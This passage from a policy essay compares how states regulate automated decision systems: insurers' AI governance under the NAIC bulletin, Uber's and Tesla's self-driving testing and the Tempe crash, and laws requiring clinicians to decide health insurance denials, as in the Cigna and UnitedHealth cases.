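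An insurer cannot escape the bulletin by adding a human reviewer. Human involvement in the final decision is one of several factors that determine how strong an insurer's controls should be. An insurer whose staff approve every output may need lighter controls, but it still needs a programme. At least on paper, this is a better design than a rule that covers only decisions made "solely" by automated systems.

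The bulletin is also weaker law because it only interprets existing statutes and can't create new offences or penalties. Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's insurance commissioner, called it "interpretive" when the NAIC adopted it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*. If an insurer has no AI programme, the regulator must still show that some decision broke an insurance statute. However, insurance departments can examine the companies they license, and Delaware's version restates the department's power to demand records about AI systems (InsureReinsure, 2025).

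The bulletin spread quickly and then nearly stopped. On May 1, 2026, the NAIC (2026) listed 24 states and the District of Columbia as adopters. All but Hawaii, which followed in December 2025, had adopted it by March 2025. Most made few or no changes to the text. The four most populous states are not among the adopters. California, Texas and New York have their own guidance, as does Colorado, and Florida is not listed at all. Adoption also shows little about how much the bulletin is used, and in 2025 Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* reported no sign yet of significant enforcement.

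### Colorado and New York go further

Colorado passed SB 21-169 in 2021, before the NAIC acted. The law, which is separate from the state's general AI statute, covers insurers' use of outside consumer data, such as credit histories and purchasing habits, and of models built on that data. Insurers may not use such data or models in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability or other protected characteristics. A use is unfair if it correlates with a protected characteristic and disproportionately harms people with that characteristic, beyond what the data's reasonable link to losses and costs would explain. The FTC asked a similar question about credit scores, but Colorado requires the insurer to answer it.

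The statute requires the commissioner to write rules for each type of insurance. Under those rules, companies must check their own models for discrimination and report the results, and an officer must attest to them. The governance rule for life insurers took effect in November 2023, and amendments extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. Under a draft testing rule from September 2023, life insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, compare approval rates, and investigate further if a statistically significant gap reached five percentage points. An insurer with excellent paperwork could fail that test, whereas under the NAIC's bulletin a regulator would see mostly paperwork.

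New York's insurance department issued a circular letter in July 2024. Like the NAIC's bulletin, it is guidance, but its procedure is more demanding. Before using outside data or AI in underwriting or pricing, an insurer should check whether doing so disproportionately affects a protected group. If it does, the insurer should look for a legitimate reason, and then for a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose. InsureReinsure's *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers* (2024) described Colorado's rules as "more prescriptive" than the bulletin. New York's letter falls between the two, with Colorado's focus on results and the bulletin's limited legal force.

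### From text to examinations

The NAIC's next step could matter more than the number of adoptions. In May 2025 it requested comments on a possible model law on AI and received 33 written responses from regulators, consumer representatives, trade groups and others (NAIC, 2025). Meanwhile it developed an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a standard set of questions about where an insurer uses AI, how it governs its systems, and which models and data carry the most risk. Twelve states piloted the tool in 2026 (Mills, *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*, 2026). The NAIC has since widened the pilot to machine learning (Law360, *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*). At the time of the NAIC's summer meeting in August 2026, AI governance was becoming part of insurers' examination files (PYMNTS, *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, 2026).

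This is convergence through joint supervision, and it would let examiners compare an insurer's answers with those of its competitors. The pilot is too recent to show whether this will change how insurers use AI, which depends on how examiners respond to bad answers.

A second NAIC group is drafting a framework for overseeing the companies that sell data and models to insurers. Insurance departments license insurers but not these suppliers, and an insurer may be unable to explain a model whose workings it has never seen. The gap is an old one, since by the FTC's account, among insurers that used credit scores, those with about half the market bought the scores from outside developers.

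### Captive reinsurers

Life insurers have already avoided a uniform rule from the same regulators on a large scale. States require life insurers to hold reserves, money set aside for future claims. Around 2000 most states adopted an NAIC model regulation that sharply raised the reserves for some policies, to levels insurers thought excessive. In 2002 South Carolina began to let insurers avoid the higher requirements by setting up captive reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers in the same corporate group. Vermont and other states passed similar laws.

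Suppose an insurer in Ohio must hold $100 million against policies that its own actuaries expect to cost $60 million. It transfers the liabilities to a captive in South Carolina. The captive holds $60 million in bonds and covers the other $40 million with a bank's letter of credit, which Ohio would not let the insurer itself count as an asset. The insurer's Ohio accounts now show the policies as fully reinsured. The customers have the same contracts with the same company, but less money backs them.

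Ralph Koijen and Motohiro Yogo (2016), in *Shadow Insurance*, found that the liabilities American life insurers had moved to lightly regulated affiliates of this kind, in the United States and offshore, rose from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012. The companies that used these affiliates held about half the market, and they passed on 25 cents of every dollar they insured in 2012, up from 2 cents in 2002. Koijen and Yogo point out that the practice may also have made life insurance cheaper, so the harm depends partly on whether the original reserves were too high. Either way, insurers clearly evaded the rules, and they needed only a few states to allow it.

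The NAIC responded first with an actuarial guideline that, from 2015, required insurers to back new transactions of this type with a minimum amount of high-quality assets but exempted older ones. It followed with a model regulation in 2016, which it later made a condition of accreditation. New reserve rules, mandatory from 2020, tied reserves more closely to expected claims, which reduced the incentive to use a captive. Insurers have continued to look for lighter rules abroad. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NAIC was adding checks on offshore reinsurance as part of a wider tightening of solvency rules.

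States have adopted the same model insurance laws without giving customers equally strong oversight. The credit act became common because its main rule cost insurers so little, and the states with real limits, such as Maryland and Idaho, departed from it. The reserve rules did cost insurers money, and they held only until some states offered a way around them. Regulators then had a strong motive to close the gap, because a life insurer that fails leaves unpaid claims in every state where it sold policies, and they could use accreditation to press one another. A state that tolerates a discriminatory pricing model mostly hurts its own residents, so other states have less reason to object. They also have little leverage, because accreditation concerns solvency.

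## Self-driving cars: when a person at the wheel counts as control

Life insurers avoided a reserve rule by sending their liabilities to another state. In December 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber similarly moved a fleet of self-driving cars out of California. Uber had argued that the state's rules did not cover the cars because an employee sat in the driver's seat, and it moved them after California rejected that argument.

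### Uber's week in San Francisco

As originally worded, California's 2012 statute applied to technology that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator" (text from the legislative database LegiScan). To test such a car, a company needed a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), $5 million of insurance, and a driver in the seat who watched the road and could take over. It also had to report crashes and, once a year, how often the technology disengaged.

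Uber opened its self-driving service on December 14, 2016, without a permit. Customers who ordered one of its cheaper rides might get a self-driving Volvo with Uber technicians in the front seats. Fortune (2016) reported that day that twenty other companies had permits, including Tesla, Ford and Google's parent Alphabet. The DMV told Uber to stop at once. Two days later Neri and Tigno (2016), lawyers in the state attorney general's office, threatened to seek an injunction.

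Anthony Levandowski, the head of Uber's self-driving programme, responded for the company in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*. He argued that the cars lacked the capability described in the definition because a person still had to monitor them at all times. He compared them to Tesla's Autopilot, which also steered and braked under a driver's supervision and needed no permit.

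The first half of this argument would have left the permit applying to nobody. The statute itself required a test driver to sit in the seat and monitor the car, so if monitoring took a car out of the definition, every company that tested lawfully would have been outside the law. The comparison with Tesla was harder to answer. A Volvo with an Uber technician at the wheel looked much like a Tesla with its owner at the wheel. Uber meant to remove the driver one day, while Tesla sold Autopilot as a feature for drivers, but the definition did not mention purpose. Levandowski complained that Uber had asked the DMV to explain the distinction and had received no answer.

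Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, suspected that Uber refused to get a permit because it did not want the public to see the information it would have to report. Money doesn't explain the refusal, because renewing a permit cost $150 a year.

On December 21, without needing a court ruling, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars because Uber had not marked them as test vehicles. Its director offered to help the company apply for a permit, according to the Los Angeles Times (2016). Fortune reported the same day that Uber had suspended the service and was looking for somewhere else to put the cars. Within a day they were on their way to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them and criticised California for over-regulating. Arizona's only rules were in a 2015 executive order, which required no application and let companies test with or without a person aboard, provided that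 someone could direct the car if necessary.

In March 2017 Uber announced that it would apply for a California permit after all, according to Reuters' *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017). The same month, the DMV proposed to close the gap. Under the California DMV's *Express Terms*, having an employee monitor the car would not affect whether it counted as an autonomous test vehicle. The department explained in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) that it wanted to prevent future uncertainty. The definition that the California DMV (2020) later published describes a test vehicle as one that needs continuous supervision by a test driver or remote operator. The supervision that Uber had offered as a reason for exemption thus became part of the definition of a regulated car.

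### The operator in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber Volvo struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one Uber operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

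The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it never detected that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, partly to filter out false alarms and partly to give the operator time to act. After that second, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the system to brake only to make a crash less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

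The operator was therefore the last safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It named her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

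The NTSB treated the operator's distraction as a predictable effect of the job, which it calls automation complacency. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and people tend to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. Uber put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, then cut the crew to one so that it could run more cars. A camera faced the operator, but managers rarely checked the footage. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones.

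This was nominal review of a car travelling at 40 miles an hour. Uber's case in San Francisco had relied on the "highly trained vehicle operators" who monitored its cars, but fifteen months later the company could not document how often it checked that they were monitoring them. The reviewer in section 1 who has 72 seconds per file has the same problem, but nobody films her and her mistakes are much harder to see.

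### What Arizona asked for

Seventeen days before the crash, Ducey had signed a new executive order requiring companies that ran cars with nobody inside to send the state a written statement that the cars met a few basic conditions. Companies that kept a person in the car did not have to send anything, so Uber filed nothing. Arizona therefore exempted Uber for having a person at the wheel, an exemption California had refused it.

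Eight days after the crash, the governor had Uber's testing suspended but did not change the rules for other developers. In October 2018 he set up a research institute to study automated vehicles and recommend policy. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, other developers could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have experts review the application before granting a permit. Arizona prosecutors did not charge Uber but did charge the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

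It is hard to say whether California's rules would have saved Herzberg. They required trained operators who actively monitored the car, but not a second operator, and a company can promise on a form that its operators will be attentive without ensuring that they are. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had measured whether any state's rules made testing safer. It also cited criticism of California's disengagement reports, which may tempt a company to leave its software in control in doubtful situations to keep the number of disengagements low.

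Pennsylvania tightened its rules after the fatal crash in Tempe, while Arizona left its own unchanged. Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced the guidance they issued in July 2018. Developers who apply to test there describe how they will deal with operators' fatigue and inattention. To test above 25 miles per hour, they need either a second person in the front seat or extra training for a lone operator. The process is voluntary, but all six developers in the state applied, and officials asked all six for more information. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 miles per hour and with two people in each car.

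### Levels of automation and Tesla

Since then, California has tied its definition to a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0 the driver does everything, perhaps with warnings. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 car watches the road itself under certain conditions, but a person must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set areas and conditions, and a Level 5 car needs no driver anywhere. Engineers call Levels 0 to 2 driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 automated driving.

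The levels describe who is responsible for watching, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 car might go an hour without needing help, but it remains at Level 2 because its maker chooses to tell the driver to keep watching. Uber's Volvos show how much discretion this gives makers. On the road in Tempe they depended on a person, as a Level 2 car does, but the NTSB judged that Uber was aiming for Level 4.

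The California Legislature's *SB 500* wrote Levels 3 to 5 into the statutory definition of an autonomous vehicle. The current text, reproduced in Legalfina's *Section § 38750*, still excludes driver assistance such as lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. A car with only driver assistance needs no permit and no $5 million of insurance, and its maker sends the DMV no disengagement reports. If the car runs a red light, the person at the wheel gets the ticket. But a 2021 federal order requires makers to report some crashes involving Level 2 systems too.

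Tesla has benefited most from this line. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software changes lanes, makes turns and stops at lights on city streets, and Tesla classes it as Level 2. The company's California testing permit dates from before Uber's dispute, but customers who use the software on public roads every day don't need one.

Tesla's ride services show that a company can change its legal position by moving an employee from one front seat to the other. When Tesla opened a service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee sat in the passenger seat and nobody sat behind the wheel. A month later it began offering rides in the San Francisco Bay Area with an employee in the driver's seat. The Bay Area cars therefore counted legally as ordinary chauffeured cars with some driver assistance, which kept the service outside California's permit system for self-driving cars.

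From 2017, Texas allowed driverless cars if they were insured, could obey traffic law and carried a recording device, and it barred cities from adding their own rules. A 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial services with no human driver. This has brought Texas closer to California's approach, though Texas relies far more on companies' own statements about their cars. Neither the Texas requirement nor California's permit system covers a car whose human driver is responsible for watching the road.

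In December 2025 California's DMV found that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving had misled buyers. Early in 2026 Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot in its California marketing and avoided a suspension of its licence to sell cars there. The dispute concerned advertising and left Tesla's Level 2 classification in place. Tesla was in the awkward position of telling regulators that its cars need constant supervision while using a product name that suggests the opposite.

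Under the California DMV's latest rules, set out in its *Order to Adopt*, a vehicle is autonomous if it can operate at Level 3 or above or if its maker designed it "with the goal" of doing so. The department may consider any relevant information, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage. The definition addresses the question Levandowski raised nine years earlier about how Uber differed from Tesla. It might also cover Tesla, whose executives have often promised cars that need no supervision. Tesla could reply that it designed the software on sale today with a different goal from the software it hopes to sell later, and the wording leaves room for that argument. But the maker's label no longer decides whether the rules apply, and a company that wants to stay outside them has to be careful about what it says in public.

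### A uniform act that names the driver

When an automated vehicle runs a red light with no person driving, someone must still be legally responsible. The Uniform Law Commission, the body behind UETA, addressed this in its *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019). Under the act, a company declares to the state that it will be the legal driver of certain vehicles. This company, called an automated-driving provider, could be the carmaker, the software developer, a fleet operator or even an insurer, as long as it meets the act's technical and legal requirements. An owner can register an automated vehicle only if a provider has accepted responsibility for it.

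Suppose a car's owner turns on its self-driving system and reads a newspaper, and the car runs a red light. Under an ordinary vehicle code, she might well get the ticket because she was sitting behind the wheel. Under the uniform act, the provider is the sole driver from when the system takes over all the driving until a person ends automated operation, so the provider is responsible regardless of where she was sitting.

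This neatly answers the question Tempe raised, but the act would not have applied there because it excludes testing. It also excludes driver assistance. If the teacher's carmaker sold the same car as Level 2 and told her to watch the road, she would be the driver again. The act could therefore make it more attractive for companies to call a product assistance rather than automated, because the driver's legal duties would then stay with the customer instead of passing to the company.

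No state appears to have enacted the Uniform Law Commission's Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act. Washington's legislature considered it in 2020 but did not pass it. The bill's sponsors acted at the Commission's request, according to the Washington State House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis HB 2470*. Advisers to the state's transportation commission thought the framework was good but lacked the details that matter for safety, and they saw no urgency. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, had different objections. Its *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* praises the text but warns states not to adopt it until the Commission fixes two problems.

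Timing probably hurt the act as well. The NTSB counted 29 states with some policy on automated driving by June 2019, a month before the Commission approved the act, though many of those policies dealt with testing, which the act did not cover. Kobayashi and Ribstein had predicted in 1999 that the Commission would be late to address fast-moving technology. Its act did come late for states that had already legislated, but it came early for those with few such cars on their roads. State vehicle codes also differ so much that the drafters left each legislature to decide how to fit the act into its own.

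It may have mattered more that no one badly needed the act. Banks wanted one rule on electronic records because their customers' transactions constantly crossed state lines. But a robotaxi company opens city by city and can deal with each state's rules as it arrives. Carmakers that sell to private owners nationwide would have gained more from uniformity, but they were selling driver assistance, which the act did not cover. Companies that wanted a single national rule could also hope for one from Congress, where bills in 2017 and 2018 would have expanded federal preemption.

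The American Legislative Exchange Council offers states a model law, the *Driving Automation System Uniformity Act*, which reserves regulation to the state and bars cities and counties from making their own rules. In 2023, states still disagreed on whether a person had to be in the car. The Transportation Policy Research Center (2023) reported that 18 states did not require anyone inside at least some automated vehicles, while eight always required an operator inside.

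### When one state's order stops cars everywhere

Few companies followed Uber out of California. The DMV counted 23 manufacturers testing with drivers in March 2017, and by January 2019 it had approved 62 permits. Over a similar period, only 16 developers sent the federal government the voluntary safety report it had requested. Companies put up with California's paperwork because the state had the engineers and, eventually, the paying passengers. A company can move a test programme, or the training of an AI model, without losing many customers, but a taxi service that leaves San Francisco loses its passengers there.

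That gives California leverage over companies that carry the public. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every state, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business the following year.

The latest case involves Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A widely shared video also showed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on another freeway. On November 11 the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways, under both its testing and public service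 permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). California's rules define an imminent hazard as a condition likely to lead to severe injury if the state waits for an investigation to finish.

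The order has no force outside California. Waymo still stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It had offered them in five areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The order covered the Bay Area and Los Angeles, but not Phoenix, Miami or Austin.

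Waymo could easily have complied in California alone, since its software tracks which road each car is on. Section 1 suggested that software weakens the California effect for this reason. But the same driving software runs in every city, so a car that misreads a closed lane near San Francisco might also misread one in Phoenix. Waymo said it wanted to evaluate its performance. It may also have considered the risk of a lawsuit in Arizona, where a lawyer for an injured road worker could show a jury California's finding and ask why Waymo had kept its cars on the freeway.

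The pause reflects Waymo's caution more than state law. Waymo described it as temporary and can end it in Phoenix, Miami or Austin without asking California. California's order also gave Arizona a public finding that a particular company's cars were unsafe on a particular kind of road, something Arizona's own rules had not produced in 2018. Arizona got that finding without changing its law, which may be one reason it has felt little pressure to change it.

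## Health insurance: the rule that a doctor must decide a denial

Health insurers put a doctor in a position similar to that of the Uber operator in Tempe, who was there to overrule the car but was watching television. Long before there were AI statutes, most states required a clinician to make the decision when an insurer refused care as medically unnecessary. Insurers kept the clinician when software took over much of the work, and patients and regulators have since argued with them over how much the clinician has to do.

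### The older rule

In utilisation review, an insurer decides whether care is medically necessary and therefore whether to pay for it. The review can happen before treatment (prior authorisation), during a hospital stay, or after the bill arrives. Staff compare the request with written criteria, such as the symptoms that justify a scan.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) reprints California's rule, which is typical. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may deny or reduce a request on grounds of medical necessity. Anyone may approve one. The insurer has five business days to decide in ordinary cases and at most 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. A denial must explain the clinical reasons and give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

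Approvals need fewer safeguards than denials because insurers lose money on mistaken approvals and so have their own reason to catch them. A mistaken denial saves the insurer money, and the patient may not know enough medicine to object.

States reached similar rules without pressure from Congress. The NAIC's model act on utilisation review, which dates from the 1990s, has a clinician in a similar specialty evaluate each denial. Two private bodies, the National Committee for Quality Assurance and URAC, accredit health plans and review companies on a similar standard, under which a nurse may approve a request but must pass a likely denial to a physician or another suitable clinician. Many employers and state regulators look for accreditation, which gave an insurer working in thirty states a reason to build a single process that ended with a doctor. But until 2024, California's rule specified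 who had to decide a denial without specifying what that person had to read first.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, at the insurer Cigna. Cigna had listed the diagnoses that justify certain tests and procedures. When the diagnosis on a bill did not match, the software marked the bill for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

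Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken her 40 hours at the average pace. The landlord's reviewer in section 1 had 72 seconds per file, sixty times as long.

The system made small claims worth denying. An ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reading the file, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as the tests themselves, so Cigna had often paid such bills without looking. The clinician rule had been protecting patients with small bills mainly by making denials expensive. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, and added it.

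Cigna also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor, appealed one for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. Cigna rejected his appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled the company seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and did not deny anyone care, because the reviews happened after treatment. It also disputed that doctors rejected claims without examining them. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, defended it as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse. He may be right about many of them, since checking a test against a list of diagnoses is simple, and a doctor who opened the file might often have agreed.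 But California's rule has no exception for easy cases. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have trouble complying with the state's law.

### Cigna in court

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that its doctors decided the claims because they approved or denied them. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and the judge held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also concluded that, if the allegations were true, a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim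 could not even oversee the algorithm, and Cigna had broken California's clinician rule.

At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' account was true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna did. Three of the six patients could not challenge PxDx because Cigna showed that the system had not handled their claims. The judge also dismissed all six patients' claims for the unpaid benefits but let them try again.

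Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its later answer to the complaint (Cigna (2025)), the company also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label matters little in this case, which depends on whether a doctor made the decision, but it could determine whether a law on AI applies to a system like PxDx.

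By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides asked the court in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to let the patients file for class certification by October 29. Trial was set for November 30, 2027. A parallel class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The suit against UnitedHealth, the parent company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, concerns software used earlier in the process. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict for members of Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits. The tool compares a patient in a skilled nursing facility with a database of past patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay.

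Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, describes the lead plaintiff's case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026). Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

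UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process that would satisfy the older clinician rule. About 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, review continuing stays and may extend coverage but not end it. If a coordinator can't establish that more care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors. According to the company, these directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the nH Predict tool. Coordinators use the tool to plan discharges and to help choose when to review each patient.

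The choice of review dates could strongly affect when a patient loses coverage. Suppose nH Predict estimates a stay of 17 days. The coordinator schedules a review for day 16, has doubts and refers the case to a physician, who ends coverage without having seen the estimate. Without the tool, the coordinator might have scheduled the review for day 25, when the patient was ready to go home. The physician made the decision, but the software influenced when the case came up for review. Potter also cites reporting by the health news site STAT that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. If so, coordinators had a strong reason to refer patients on the software's schedule.

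In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cited an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict tool. Because the insurer adopted both together, the software's separate effect can't be determined from the increase. The court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the tool works, whether the company designed it to replace physicians, the savings it expected, and how it evaluated and paid coordinators. The court did not require the company to produce the source code or underlying data.

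Critics often say nH Predict has a 90% error rate, a figure that comes from the complaint. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 18 reversals are weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials.

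No court has ruled on the merits. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs must ask for class certification by December 31, 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. In August 2026 the plaintiffs were opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a late defence about how insurance prices are set (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action.

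### California's answer and five later laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1120 in September 2024. The older rule barred any "individual" other than a clinician from denying care, which did not cover software. Under the new text, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician must decide by reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, so a doctor who approves 50 denials in ten seconds has not met the requirement.

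The act covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it would not matter whether PxDx counts as an algorithm. A tool must use the patient's own clinical information and may not rely solely on data about groups. Regulators may inspect the tool, and they must check compliance when they survey health plans and report on it. They can fine a plan, and a wilful violation is a crime.

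Other states followed quickly. The table compares their new provisions, which add to whatever clinician rule each state already had.

| Law | What must the clinician review? | How far may the insurer rely on software? | How can the state check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 (2024) | The record and the treating provider's recommendation | Software may not deny, delay or modify care | Inspects the tool and surveys the plan |
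| Maryland HB 820 (2025) | No new duty, but the software must use the patient's record | Software may not deny, delay or modify care | Inspects the tool |
| Texas SB 815 (2025) | No new duty | Software may not make a denial, even partly | Audits its use at any time |
| Arizona HB 2175 (2025) | Each denial individually | The medical director may not rely solely on any other source's recommendation | No new power |
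| Nebraska LB 77 (2025) | No new duty | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial | Insurer discloses its use of AI |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 (2026) | The denial and the plan's terms | A denial may not rest solely on AI output | Insurer keeps audit logs and describes its process to the state |

Texas has the strictest wording on software, which, read literally, could apply to a physician who gives some weight to a program's recommendation. But Texas also permits software for administrative support, and UnitedHealth could argue that choosing a review date is administrative. California's ban has a similar weakness, because scheduling a review is not a denial. Arizona's rule applies whether the recommendation comes from a program or a nurse, which avoids arguments about what counts as AI.

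The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), which the governor signed on June 2, repeats much of California's list of duties almost word for word, including the ban on relying solely on group data. But it weakens California's central rule, the ban on software denials. An insurer in Colorado may not issue a denial based solely on an AI system's output "without human review and approval of the denial" by a competent professional. The clinician must review the denial and the plan's terms, but the act does not mention the patient's record at that point. Nor does it use the definition of meaningful human review in Colorado's general AI act of 2026.

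Cigna could argue that a doctor who clicked to approve a batch of denials had also reviewed them. The 2025 ruling suggests that a court would be sceptical. But Cigna might not need this argument in Colorado, because the act covers only "artificial intelligence systems", and a fixed list of diagnoses arguably isn't one.

The act's requirements for records and disclosure are stronger. From January 2027 insurers must keep audit logs and tell the state where in the process they use AI and who reviews its output. These duties also apply to organisations that manage behavioural health care, but the "solely" rule covers only "a carrier's denial". The organisations must disclose *whether* a person has to approve a denial, which suggests the legislature expected some of them not to require it. The law firm Snell & Wilmer notes that lawmakers narrowed the bill considerably before passing it, and that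 the federal lawsuit delaying Colorado's general AI act does not affect this one.

### Whether doctors correct the software

Most of these laws depend on a clinician noticing when the software is wrong. The closest experiments, which involve doctors making diagnoses, give some reason to doubt that clinicians will.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. An accurate AI model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11 points. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly reduce the harm.

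*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a small 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested whether training helps. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI, including how to check its answers. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a chatbot, which they were free to ignore. Half the doctors received correct advice throughout, and the other half received advice with errors inserted in three cases. The doctors given flawed advice scored about 73%, against 85% for the rest.

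People without medical training can defer to AI even more. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Participants given no AI advice or unbiased advice picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90% of the time.

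None of these experiments tested insurers' medical directors, who may know their criteria better than a hospital doctor knows an unfamiliar case. But the doctors in the trials had time to think and no financial interest in the answer. A medical director works for a company that saves money when it denies a request, and may have thousands of cases waiting. Reviewers might also feel pressed to rubber-stamp the software's decisions even if an insurer used it only to approve requests, according to a report that the journalist Gennady Sheyner quoted in covering SB 1120.

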